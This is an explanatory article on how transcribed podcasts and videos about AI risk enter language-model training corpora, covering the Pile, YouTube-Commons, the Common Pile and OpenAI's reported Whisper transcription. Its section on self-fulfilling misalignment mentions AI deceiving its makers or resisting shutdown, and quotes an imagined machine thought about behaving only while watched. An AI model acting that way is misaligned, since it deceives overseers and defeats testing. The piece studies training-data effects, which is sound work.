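# AI-risk podcasts and videos as training text for language models

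## How recorded speech about AI becomes training text

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, and their developers need a great deal of it. Most of this text was originally written, as web pages, books, scientific papers or computer code, but a smaller part is transcribed speech. Some of that speech comes from long interviews and explainer videos about the dangers of AI, in which people describe how a future system might deceive its makers or resist a shutdown. Whether this material reaches training data, and whether it does any harm there, depends partly on how the speech is turned into text.

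A model that trains on text can use a recording only after a person or software has transcribed it. Podcasts are distributed as audio files, so a transcript may not exist until an outsider makes one. To study English-language podcasts from May and June 2020, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024) downloaded 1.3 million episodes for *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* and ran the audio through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software. After discarding failures, they had 1.1 million transcripts containing 6.6 billion words.

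Videos often have captions, a transcript that the player shows in short timed lines. Uploaders can write or correct these themselves (human-made captions). YouTube also produces automatic captions by speech recognition and, according to YouTube's *Add subtitles and captions*, publishes them automatically.

### Tokens, corpora and training stages

A training corpus is all the text on which a developer trains a model. Developers measure its size in tokens, the units that software splits text into before a model processes it. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens of English at about 75 words, though the exact count depends on the model.

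Most corpora draw heavily on web crawls, which are mass downloads of web pages. The best known is Common Crawl, which goes back to 2008. In *The Pile*, which describes an early open corpus, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) noted that most large language models of the time took most or all of their data from Common Crawl. Crawled pages vary a lot in quality, so developers use quality filters, which are rules or classifiers for choosing which pages to keep.

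Training then goes in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of general text. Post-training comes last and turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for good results. Many developers now add midtraining in between, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition, and they use it for any phase between the other two. The data in that phase typically lean towards specialised material such as code and mathematics, with some general text mixed in.

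The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its Olmo 3 family of models, which gives an idea of the relative sizes of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to get the model used to long documents. The developers drew the pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, and some documents could appear in the mix more than once. The model may therefore have trained on a given document in the pool several times, once, or not at all. Repeating or adding documents of one kind so that they make up more of the corpus is called upsampling. Gao and colleagues upsampled Wikipedia in the Pile, so a model trains on it three times in each full pass over the dataset.

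An interview transcript would ordinarily be included in pretraining as one of a great many web documents. A developer who valued it could also select it for midtraining, where it would have far more influence.

### Three routes from a recording to a corpus

Who was responsible for creating a transcript, and who chose to train on it, depends on how the text reached the training corpus.

Some podcast makers publish transcripts on their own websites, either paying a transcriber or running software and correcting the output. A web crawler then copies the page along with everything else it finds. The model's developer picks crawl snapshots and sets filters rather than choosing individual pages, and may never know that the transcript was there. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) started from 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for *The Common Pile v0.1*, an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed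 text. They kept pages that carried an open licence, removed near-duplicates and applied rule-based filters against low-quality pages. They checked by hand only the thousand web domains with the most text. In a process like this, a page of dialogue has to pass the same filters as a news article. A website can tell crawlers to stay away, though this works only if the crawlers are set to comply. Kandpal and colleagues point to a sharp increase, in mid-2023, in the number of sites that block AI crawlers.

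Captions are written by the uploader or generated by the platform, and a dataset builder then downloads them from the platform. The builder decides whether to use captions and which kind, and the two kinds differ a good deal in quality. For the Pile, Gao and colleagues took human-made captions from YouTube. Other builders start from an existing collection. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a pretraining dataset, mainly for Dutch, whose builders took English and Spanish transcripts from YouTube-Commons. They stripped out markers such as "[laughter]" as far as they could, then ran the text through a translation model. The words of someone who spoke English in a video can thus end up in a training corpus in Dutch, after three or four decisions that went beyond anything the speaker agreed to.

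A developer can also skip the existing text, download the audio and transcribe it, in which case the developer decides both what to transcribe and what to train on. Kandpal and colleagues, who call transcribed speech a "historically underutilized source of text data", hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels with openly licensed videos and ran over 470,000 hours of them through Whisper. OpenAI reportedly transcribed a million hours of YouTube videos. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) reports collecting about 9 million hours of audio from the internet for a model that handles speech as well as text. Its developers transcribed mainly the podcasts, because podcasts tend to have cleaner recordings and clearer speech, so speech recognition makes fewer mistakes on them. A long studio interview between two people with good microphones is therefore close to ideal material.

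Some of these routes are easier for outsiders to check than others. A transcript page is public, and anyone can search an open corpus for its address or its sentences. Captions are public too, at least while the video stays up. When a developer transcribes audio in-house, the text may never be published, and outsiders learn of it only if the developer reports it or somebody leaks it. A model may therefore have trained on a podcast even if the podcaster never published a transcript.

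### From hours to tokens

Comparing podcasts and videos with training corpora requires converting hours of speech into tokens. At an assumed 150 words a minute, an unhurried pace close to that of an audiobook, an hour contains 150 × 60 = 9,000 words. At 75 words per 100 tokens, that is 9,000 ÷ 0.75 = 12,000 tokens.

The rule of 12,000 tokens an hour is probably a little low. *The Spotify Podcast Dataset* (Clifton, Pappu and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 5,728 words per episode and an average length of 31.6 minutes, or 181 words a minute, which is about 14,500 tokens an hour. Talk radio falls between the rule and this figure, since *RadioTalk* (2019) reports roughly 2.8 billion words from 284,000 hours, or about 9,900 words an hour. Real transcripts also contain speaker names and sometimes timestamps, which add tokens. An estimate based on the rule could easily be 20% too small,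 but for most purposes here that hardly matters, because the quantities it is compared with are so much larger.

A thousand hours of interviews come to 12 million tokens, or about 0.0002% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If a developer put the same interviews into midtraining, they would make up only 0.012% of the midtraining data. Litterer and colleagues got 6.6 billion words from two months of English-language podcasts on every subject, and even those amount to only 8.8 billion tokens, or 0.15% of the pretraining data.

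### How talk differs from an essay

An interview about AI risk records at least two people thinking aloud, while an essay has one author who has had time to revise. Clifton and colleagues describe podcasts as a mixture of unscripted conversation, turn-taking, interviews, monologue and argument. Spontaneous speech is also full of disfluencies, such as filler words, repetitions, corrections and hesitations. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses these as signs that a podcast is unscripted. Human editors tend to remove disfluencies. Speakers also hedge and take things back mid-sentence, and a claim and its qualification can be several turns apart.

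Podcasts use a narrower vocabulary than written text, at least in Japanese. *Quantifying and Bridging the Spoken–Written Vocabulary Gap in Japanese TTS* (2026) compared samples of equal size and found nearly twice as many distinct words in written text as in podcasts.

For AI risk in particular, it matters more that speakers act out a machine's thoughts. A guest explaining how a system might fool its testers might say, "I know they're watching me, so I'll behave until they stop." An essayist would more likely write that a system which knew it was being tested might behave until the test was over, or would at least put the thought in quotation marks. Listeners can tell from the guest's tone that this is acting, but in a transcript little marks the first-person sentence as an imagined machine's thought unless the transcriber adds quotation marks or the surrounding talk makes it clear.

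Without speaker labels, a host's provocation and a guest's rebuttal can read as if one person held both views. A model may well be able to work out who said what from context, as human readers often can, but it has less information to go on. Whisper does not tell speakers apart, which Litterer and colleagues count as a key limitation. They used separate software to split recordings by voice, but it was so slow that they ran it on only 370,000 of their 1.1 million episodes. It found two or more speakers in 63% of those, but gave them only generic labels. The team also trained a classifier to find the names of hosts and guests in episode descriptions and opening remarks, and it found at least one name for 49% of all episodes. It mistakenly listed the actor Ryan Reynolds as a host because of an advertisement that ran on many shows. The Google software behind the Spotify dataset does better than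 Whisper at separating speakers, attaching a speaker number to each word.

Automatic transcripts also contain errors. When Clifton and colleagues checked 1,600 of them by hand in 2020, they found a word error rate of 18.1%, and the software had recognised 81.8% of names correctly. Speech recognition has improved since, but older transcripts keep their errors. YouTube's *Use automatic captioning* encourages creators to review their automatic captions for mistakes. It also mentions a default setting that replaces "potentially inappropriate" words with a bracketed blank; human-made captions keep those words.

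Transcription errors can leave several copies of the same conversation in a corpus. One interview can arrive as an edited web page, as automatic captions and as a developer's own transcript, and corpus builders try to remove such repeats. The near-duplicate filter that Kandpal and colleagues used on web pages requires an 80% overlap in short sequences of words. A rough transcript with an error in every fifth or sixth word would probably fall well short of that overlap with a polished version, so both would stay in the corpus.

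### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

What the transcripts say may matter because of a hypothesis that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put forward in March 2025 under his online name, TurnTrout. TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, argued that a model which learns to predict texts about powerful AI with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means AI behaviour that goes against what its makers intend. The worry is that training on sentences of the form "AI deceives" strengthens the model's tendency to deceive when it later acts as an AI, rather than just teaching it that deception exists, which any capable model will learn. People disagree about how seriously to take this. Turner himself called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in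 Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, explained its lack of concern in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of the hypothesis. Turner did not ask people to stop discussing AI risk. After a reader raised the issue, he added a note to his post saying that the place to intervene is AI training, and that self-censorship by pessimists would in any case be too small to matter among trillions of other tokens.

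## The Pile's YouTube Subtitles and its openly licensed successors

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot find out whether a model trained on a given interview. The Pile is an exception, because the research group EleutherAI released it on 1 January 2021 along with the code that produced it. The group's members built the dataset in their own time and without funding. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Jurassic-1 among the early models that trained on it. One of the Pile's 22 components, YouTube Subtitles, consists of captions from YouTube videos.

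### How EleutherAI collected the captions

Sid Black, a founder of EleutherAI, built the component in three steps, starting with a list of search queries. According to Gao and colleagues, the team picked some queries by hand, prompted GPT-3 (then OpenAI's newest language model) for more like them, threw out the bad suggestions and repeated this until the list was long enough. The list centred on educational topics but went well beyond them. It had 495 terms, according to Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*, an investigation published jointly with Wired in 2024. The terms included "quantum chromodynamics", "cake recipe" and "flat earth".

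A script then searched YouTube for each term, collected 1,000 video addresses per term and removed duplicates. Finally, it downloaded every human-made caption track for each video, in all available languages, and ignored automatic captions.

Many videos had captions in more than one language. For these, the script cut each caption track into one-minute blocks and grouped the versions of each minute together in random order, each under a header naming its language. A document might give the first minute in Arabic, English and German, then the second in German, Arabic and English. If a video had captions in only one language, the document contained just the captions, with no headers.

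The finished component covers 173,651 videos. The 495 searches, with 1,000 results each, could find at most 495,000 different videos, so at least 35% of the videos found must have had human-made captions in some language. The share was probably higher, because many searches must have returned the same videos.

Gao and colleagues print two randomly chosen samples of the text. One, from a science lesson about fats in milk, runs in short lines, as it would on screen. The other, from a television report, is in capital letters, with the presenter's name before his words. The script seems to have kept the captioner's layout, so an interview in the dataset has speaker labels only if somebody typed them.

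### How much text there is

The captions take up 3.73 GiB, or about 4 billion bytes. Gao and colleagues measured 0.4349 tokens per byte for this component, using the tokenizer of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. That gives

3.73 × 1,073,741,824 × 0.4349 ≈ 1.74 billion tokens.

The team gave extra weight to small sources and to those they considered high-quality. One pass through the full Pile therefore includes the captions twice, or about 3.5 billion tokens in total. The captions make up 0.60% of the weighted dataset by bytes but closer to 0.9% by tokens, because they yield more tokens per byte than most of the Pile.

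The high ratio suggests that a lot of the text is not English. GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on English web pages and breaks other languages into smaller pieces. Gao and colleagues found about 0.23 tokens per byte for English web pages, while the ratio is 0.39 for the proceedings of the European Parliament, which are in 21 languages. Proof News counted 489 million words in YouTube Subtitles, which would be only about 650 million tokens if they were all ordinary English. At 9,000 words an hour, 489 million English words would be about 54,000 hours of speech, but the actual figure is probably a good deal lower because many of the words are translations of others in the dataset.

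Translations also affect how much text each kind of talk contributes. An hour-long interview captioned only in English comes to about 12,000 tokens. A 15-minute conference talk comes to about 3,000 in English, but if volunteers have subtitled it in 20 languages, the document has at least 60,000. So a short, popular talk about AI could take up five times as much of the corpus as a long interview that examines the same claims in detail.

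The captions were also unlike most of the web text that models had trained on before. Gao and colleagues trained three models of equal size on equal amounts of text: one on the Pile, one on lightly processed Common Crawl pages and one on CC-100, a version of Common Crawl filtered for quality. They then measured how well each model predicted unseen text, in bits per byte (lower is better). On YouTube captions, the Pile model scored 1.43, the lightly processed Common Crawl model 1.56 and the CC-100 model 2.33. The CC-100 filter removes pages that differ too much from Wikipedia, and Gao and colleagues suspect that this hurt the model on varied text in general. That explanation seems plausible for spoken language, though stray foreign-language text may account for part of the gap. Dataset builders who download captions directly do not have to apply such a filter.

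The team removed near-duplicates only within two of the Pile's components, both drawn from web pages. The same interview could therefore appear both as a web page and as captions.

### What it could hold about AI risk

A talk about AI risk could get into YouTube Subtitles only if one of the 495 searches returned it, it had human-made captions, and it was online early enough.

The caption rule probably excluded the most material. YouTube can caption a two-hour conversation automatically, but captioning it by hand takes hours or costs money. According to Biderman and colleagues, the captions in the dataset came from video owners or volunteers. This favours lectures, broadcasters and channels with a budget or a devoted audience over informal interviews. Human captioning leaves fewer misheard names and technical terms, but the selection makes the dataset a poor guide to how people on YouTube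 were talking about AI at the time.

Biderman and colleagues give 1 July 2020 as the cutoff for the videos. The dataset therefore lacks the large public debate that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, as well as everything podcast guests have since said about particular chatbots deceiving their users or resisting their developers. Any AI-risk talk it contains comes from a period when the subject was much smaller and more theoretical, and speakers had few real systems to cite as examples.

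Proof News quotes 12 of the 495 search terms, and none of those concerns AI. A list built around education could easily have included "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", but the quoted terms don't show whether this one did.

The published accounts also do not establish whether any channel about AI risk is in the dataset. Proof News built a tool for looking up channels and videos, but its report names no such channel. A failed search would not prove that a video is absent, because the tool sometimes misses videos that are in the dataset, according to a Proof News warning quoted in *Investigation reveals Apple, Nvidia and others used YouTube videos to train AI*. A channel like Robert Miles's, which explains AI safety, could have qualified if its captions and dates fitted.

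Even a channel in the dataset may have only a few of its videos there. Proof News found 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels, an average of fewer than four per channel. The educational series Crash Course has 871 videos, but the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee has seven and MrBeast, one of the most popular creators on YouTube, has two. If 100 hour-long interviews about AI risk were included, with English captions only, they would come to 1.2 million tokens, or about 0.07% of YouTube Subtitles. Counting both passes, they would be about 0.0006% of the tokens a model trains on in the weighted Pile.

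Written arguments about AI risk could get into the Pile much more easily than spoken ones. For another component, the team downloaded every paper on the preprint server arXiv up to July 2020 and dropped only those that failed to convert to plain text. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited paper from 2016, would have been included without anyone having to search for it, unless its files failed to convert. A model trained on the Pile therefore probably learned about AI risk mostly from writing.

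### The Proof News investigation

YouTube Subtitles received little public attention until Proof News reported on it. The dataset is plain text with no channel names, so the reporters identified the creators by matching captions to videos on YouTube. More than 12,000 of the videos had since disappeared. The named sources include Khan Academy, MIT, Harvard, the BBC and several American late-night shows, as well as 146 videos of a talking parrot called Einstein. None of the creators Proof News spoke to had known their words were in the dataset.

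The reporters found from companies' research papers and posts that Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg, Databricks and Anthropic had all trained models on the Pile. Apple's model was OpenELM, released in April 2024.

Anthropic and Salesforce confirmed that they had used the Pile. Jennifer Martinez, a spokesperson for Anthropic, said that the company had used it for its assistant Claude and that it contained "a very small subset of YouTube subtitles". She added that YouTube's terms covered direct use of the platform, which was distinct from using the Pile, and referred questions about possible violations to the Pile's authors. Caiming Xiong of Salesforce said that the company had built its model for academic and research purposes from a publicly available dataset. Salesforce released the model publicly in 2022, and people have downloaded it at least 86,000 times. Nvidia declined to comment,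 and Apple, Bloomberg, Databricks and EleutherAI did not respond.

Developers who used the Pile could pick components instead of taking all of it. For each component, Biderman and colleagues list papers that used it for training. An early Anthropic paper appears under several components, including arXiv and the film subtitles, and so does Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Nvidia and Microsoft. The list for YouTube Subtitles is empty, but it may well be incomplete, and it dates from before Claude's release. The evidence that Proof News gathered concerns the Pile as a whole, and Martinez did not say in the quoted statement whether Anthropic kept the YouTube captions when it trained Claude. Some of the named models were probably trained on the captions, since taking the whole Pile was simplest, but this has to be checked model by model.

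The creators objected mainly to the lack of consent and payment. David Pakman, whose political show had nearly 160 videos in the dataset, said that companies should pay him if they profit from his work. Dave Wiskus, head of the streaming service Nebula, called the practice theft. Julie Walsh Smith, whose company produces Crash Course, said the company was frustrated to see its educational videos used without consent. None of the creators quoted in the report asked what a model might learn from their captions. Salesforce's developers had considered this question for the Pile as a whole, warning in their research paper that its profanity and its biases concerning gender and some religious groups could cause safety problems. Proof News found thousands of examples of profanity in YouTube Subtitles, as well as racial and gender slurs.

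The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in a post with the same title as the investigation, pointed out that the story was not new. The Pile was four years old, and developers had used it widely for most of that time. EleutherAI had never hidden where the captions came from. In their original paper, Gao and colleagues marked the component as public but as neither compliant with YouTube's terms nor covered by the authors' consent. They argued that their use did little extra harm because the text was heavily processed and particular files were hard to identify, but Proof News later identified them. The Pile is no longer on its official download site, but file-sharing services still carry it, so deleting a video today does not remove its captions from the copies in circulation.

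### What the Pile's authors wrote about alignment

The paper introducing the Pile discusses at some length what the dataset might mean for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Connor Leahy wrote the analysis. He and his co-authors acknowledged serious concern that AI might soon outperform humans at all economically relevant tasks while alignment remained unsolved, and accepted that the Pile could hasten this. They argued that halting technology is extremely difficult and that researchers can solve alignment only by developing and testing real systems.

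The Pile paper also considers whether harmful text in the training data would make models harmful. It argues that trying to fix bad outputs "from the training set side" is unproductive, which conflicts with the remedy now under discussion for self-fulfilling misalignment. The paper reasons that a person who reads a racist article does not automatically become a racist, and that a capable model should likewise be able to understand objectionable material and decide to ignore it. On this view, removing such text would even be a loss, because a model can use it to learn what to avoid.

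Gao and colleagues concede that models could not yet do this in 2020, which is an obvious weakness in the argument, so they left some material out. They excluded the US Congressional Record after finding a large amount of extremely racist material in it, and a site of erotic stories partly because of racial stereotypes. None of the exclusions they list concerns text about AI. The analogy with racism may also fit such text poorly, because a model reading that AI systems deceive their makers is reading about things like itself, not about other people. Supporters of the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis think that this makes the difference, but Gao and colleagues ran no experiment to test it.

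### YouTube-Commons

Later dataset builders tried to avoid the consent problem by using only videos whose uploaders had opted into a Creative Commons licence. On YouTube this means CC BY, which lets anyone copy and adapt a work if they credit its creator.

Pleias, a French AI company, released YouTube-Commons, the first large collection of this kind, in April 2024. Princeton University describes it as transcripts of 2 million videos from more than 400,000 channels, and Makaryan, in *Transcribing YouTube Videos for LLM Training*, puts it at nearly 30 billion words. It soon grew to 3,156,703 videos, 721,136 channels and nearly 45 billion words, according to Oumi, which publishes open-source software for training models.

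Most of those words are machine translations. The 3.2 million videos have 22.7 million transcripts, about seven each. If translations are roughly as long as the originals, the spoken words total a little over 6 billion, or about 8 billion tokens at the English rate. That is several times the size of YouTube Subtitles, and the captions don't have to be human-made. The translations repeat each video about seven times in different languages, which gives these videos extra weight that nobody chose to give them.

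The original transcripts seem to have come from YouTube itself. Pleias later explained in *YouTube Commons and EUVoxCommons* that it is making new ones with speech recognition because YouTube's are "frequently faulty". The new version will be larger, with 4,363,162 videos and 1,094,136 hours planned in three batches. Only the first batch, with 287,273 hours, is immediately available. The planned total is about as much audio as OpenAI reportedly transcribed. Pleias' table of languages lists 67% of the hours as English, but the same page gives 40% elsewhere. If the table is right, the English part would come to almost 9 billion tokens. A published sample contains videos from as late as 2026, so this version can include the debate since ChatGPT.

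Outsiders can check YouTube-Commons much more easily than the Pile. Each entry gives the video's title, channel and date, so anyone can search for a show by name. Proof News had to reconstruct that information for the Pile. The published descriptions of YouTube-Commons do not mention any AI-risk shows.

The dataset has entered at least two training corpora. The Dutch project GPT-NL took transcripts from it, and Pleias included it in Common Corpus, a collection of 2 trillion tokens. *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (Willison, 2024) lists it with Wikipedia and Stack Exchange in a group of web sources totaling 132 billion tokens, so YouTube transcripts make up at most 6.6% of Common Corpus. If Pleias included all 45 billion words, or about 60 billion tokens, their share is probably nearer 3%. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on text from Common Corpus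 to compare it with their own dataset.

### The YouTube part of the Common Pile

EleutherAI returned to YouTube for the Common Pile, which it built with several universities and companies. The builders rejected YouTube-Commons because of licence laundering, in which somebody uploads another person's work under an open licence they had no right to give. A search for CC BY videos also finds these copies, so Kandpal and colleagues hand-picked channels that consistently published original material. The result includes lectures, tutorials, reviews, video essays, speeches and vlogs.

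The builders of this collection transcribed videos with Whisper, so a video could be included whether it had professional subtitles, poor automatic captions or none at all. They started with 1,129,692 transcripts, removed those that were not mainly in English, were very short or scored as toxic, and replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. This left 998,104 transcripts with 18.6 GB of text. Since Whisper adds no speaker labels, interviews in this collection would normally lack them.

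The transcripts come to about 5.4 billion tokens before filtering and 4.7 billion after. The unfiltered total is close to the 5.6 billion predicted by the rule of 12,000 tokens an hour for 470,000 hours.

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T. Transcripts made up 0.47% of the pretraining mix, close to the share that captions had in the original Pile. The builders repeated many sources six times, including Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, but used the transcripts only once. The larger run, Comma v0.1-2T, went through the whole mix twice. Both models finished with a short stage on about 38 billion tokens of text that the builders considered especially good, and this text did not include the YouTube transcripts.

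### Licences and AI-risk shows

The amount of talk about AI risk in YouTube-Commons and the Common Pile depends first on whether the people who make it choose CC BY. Neither collection's documentation covers this. Kandpal and colleagues describe the genres they collected but do not list the channels in their paper, and neither project has published a count by topic. YouTube labels Creative Commons videos on their pages, so a survey would be possible.

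Few of the big interview shows probably qualify, because a podcast funded by advertising has little to gain from letting strangers republish its episodes. Universities, conferences and non-profit groups have more reason to allow it, since they usually want their talks to reach more people. If so, openly licensed talk about AI risk would include more lectures and panel discussions and less of the speculative back-and-forth of long interviews. Some creators also choose Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations, perhaps for transcripts on their own websites. Kandpal and colleagues do not count these licences as open and excluded material released under them.

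Licence laundering could bring interviews into a dataset without their makers' consent. If a fan account reposts a popular podcast episode and marks it CC BY, a dataset built by relying on that label will include the transcript. This could have happened in YouTube-Commons, which covers hundreds of thousands of channels. It is less likely in the Common Pile, where people looked at each channel, though its *Creative Commons YouTube* warns that some licences may still be wrong.

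The table applies the rules of the three datasets to some typical cases. "Possible" means only that no rule excludes the video.

| Video | YouTube Subtitles | YouTube-Commons | Common Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview from 2019, human-made captions, ordinary licence | Possible, if a search found it | No | No |
| Interview from 2019, automatic captions only, ordinary licence | No | No | No |
| Lecture from 2019, automatic captions only, CC BY | No | Possible | Possible, if its channel was chosen |
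| Interview from 2023, human-made captions, ordinary licence | No | No | No |
| Interview from 2023, automatic captions only, CC BY | No | Possible | Possible, if its channel was chosen |
| Interview from 2023, reposted by a stranger as CC BY | No | Possible | Unlikely |

The fourth row probably describes most of the well-known AI-risk interviews of recent years, and none of the three datasets would take them from the show's own channel. Even if the Common Pile contained 1,000 hours of openly licensed talk about AI risk, which would be a remarkable amount, that would be only 12 million tokens, or about 0.26% of its YouTube transcripts and 0.0012% of the text used in the smaller Comma training run.

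## OpenAI's reported transcription of a million hours of YouTube

On 6 April 2024, The New York Times reported in *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.* that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on the text. These transcripts are the largest collection anyone has reported, and unlike the collections described so far, outsiders cannot inspect them. Nearly everything known about them comes from that article, which relies on anonymous sources.

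### What the newspaper's sources described

By late 2021, according to these sources, OpenAI had used up the reputable English-language text it could find online. Its researchers had already taken computer code from GitHub, databases of chess moves, and descriptions of school tests and homework from the website Quizlet. They needed much more for GPT-4. Employees discussed transcribing podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos, generating text with AI, and buying start-ups that had collected a lot of data.

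OpenAI then built Whisper, and a team used it to transcribe the videos. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, led the development of GPT-4 and reportedly helped collect the videos. Some employees discussed whether this broke YouTube's rules. They knew they were in a legal grey area but believed the training was fair use, a doctrine in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

The New York Times also reported that Google, which owns YouTube, had transcribed YouTube videos to train its own models. Some Google employees reportedly knew about OpenAI's transcription but did not intervene, because a complaint could have drawn attention to Google's practice.

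The number of sources differs from claim to claim:

| Claim | Anonymous sources | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had run out of text by late 2021 | 8 | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI made Whisper to transcribe YouTube videos and podcasts | 6 | Nothing specific |
| A team transcribed more than a million hours | Apparently 3 | OpenAI uses "numerous sources" of data |
| Brockman helped to collect the videos | 2 | Brockman referred questions to OpenAI |
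| Google transcribed YouTube videos for its models | 5 | Its models "are trained on some YouTube content" |
| Some Google employees knew about OpenAI's collection | 2 | Google had no knowledge of OpenAI's practices |

OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the transcription. Google confirmed that it trains on YouTube content and said its agreements with creators allow this, but did not mention transcripts. In the following days, a Google spokesman said only that he had "seen unconfirmed reports" about OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*.

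The report is probably broadly correct. Several people gave consistent accounts, OpenAI had an obvious motive and a suitable tool, and it did not deny the story when given the chance. The exact figure is less certain, because it is a round number that seems to come from three people. The newspaper also disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over its own articles at the time. The article does not say how much text remained after OpenAI removed duplicates and low-quality material, and OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the dataset in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

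### How Whisper works

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues, including Brockman, describe it in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). They trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts.

Whisper processes a recording in 30-second windows. It converts each window into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing how strong the sound is at each pitch over time. A neural network called the encoder turns the spectrogram into a more abstract representation. A second network, the decoder, then generates the transcript one token at a time, predicting each token from the encoded sound and the tokens before it.

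The decoder is therefore close to a language model with sound as an extra input. This helps it transcribe "weights" rather than "waits" in a sentence about neural networks. It also means that Whisper can produce fluent text with no basis in the recording when the sound is unclear or nobody is speaking.

Whisper's lack of speaker labels was deliberate. Many of the training transcripts included speakers' names, so early versions inserted names too, and these were almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names. If OpenAI made some of its YouTube transcripts with an earlier version, those transcripts could contain invented names.

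Whisper also tends to drop filler words and false starts, because human transcribers usually leave them out. Its transcripts have full punctuation and look more like ordinary prose than the automatic captions of the time did.

### Errors and invented sentences

Radford and colleagues report that the best version of Whisper available in 2022 had an average word error rate of 12.8% across a varied set of English recordings. In 2025 the newer large-v3 version averaged about 7.4% on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison of speech-recognition software, where the leading system, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, averaged about 5.6%. The test recordings differ, so the fall from 12.8% to 7.4% may overstate or understate Whisper's improvement. Clear studio speech is easier to transcribe than most of these recordings, and a panel discussion recorded at the back of a hall is harder.

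Word error rates count all words equally, but errors are more common in rare words and names. Whisper is likely to mistranscribe "corrigibility", the technical term for an AI system's willingness to accept correction, and the surnames of many researchers. It usually replaces such a word with a more familiar one that sounds similar. The sentence still reads well, so the error is hard for a quality filter to catch.

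Invented text is a rarer error. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts of 13,140 short recordings contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they introduced violence or made false claims about people. Many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder, and long pauses made inventions more likely, so the rate for a fluent podcast guest should be lower.

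Whisper does worst on recordings with no speech. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) traced over 75% of its invented transcripts of such recordings to three of the decoder's 20 attention heads (the parts of a network that determine which earlier information to use). Retraining those heads reduced the inventions by more than 80% and hardly affected accuracy on speech. This fix came years after GPT-4, and the videos OpenAI transcribed would have included plenty of music, applause and silence.

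A million hours of audio contain 120 million windows of 30 seconds. If Whisper invented something in only one window in a thousand, a tenth of the rate reported in *Careless Whisper*, the transcripts would contain 120,000 invented passages. That is a tiny amount of text in a training corpus, and it would do little harm for most subjects, but a model could learn from any single interview a sentence that the guest never said.

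### How much text a million hours is

At the rate used throughout, 9,000 words or 12,000 tokens an hour, the collection comes to

1,000,000 × 9,000 = 9 billion words, or 12 billion tokens.

A million hours of transcripts would be about seven times the size of the Pile's YouTube Subtitles and a little over twice the size of the Common Pile's unfiltered YouTube transcripts. Music and silence would lower the total, and fast speech would raise it. At the speaking pace of the podcasts in the Spotify dataset, the transcripts would come to 14.5 billion tokens.

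OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4's training corpus, but The New York Times gives figures for other models of the period. Twelve billion tokens of transcripts would be 4% of the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3, 0.9% of the 1.4 trillion used for DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, and 0.3% of the 3.6 trillion used for Google's PaLM 2. The share in GPT-4 was therefore probably below 1%, unless OpenAI repeated the transcripts. OpenAI built a new speech-recognition system to get this small share, so the researchers may have valued the kind of text as well as the amount. The newspaper described it as "new conversational text", which was scarce on the web and is useful for a model that has to hold conversations.

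A million hours is also a small part of YouTube, so the team must have been very selective. According to YouTube, users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, so the whole collection matches about 33 hours of uploads.

### Whether it contains AI-risk interviews

Whether the transcripts included any AI-risk videos depends mainly on how the team chose what to transcribe, which nobody has publicly described. If YouTube had 300 long interviews and lectures about AI risk by the end of 2021, and the team picked one in every 1,000 YouTube videos at random, the chance of getting at least one of the 300 would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. At one in every 100, it would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

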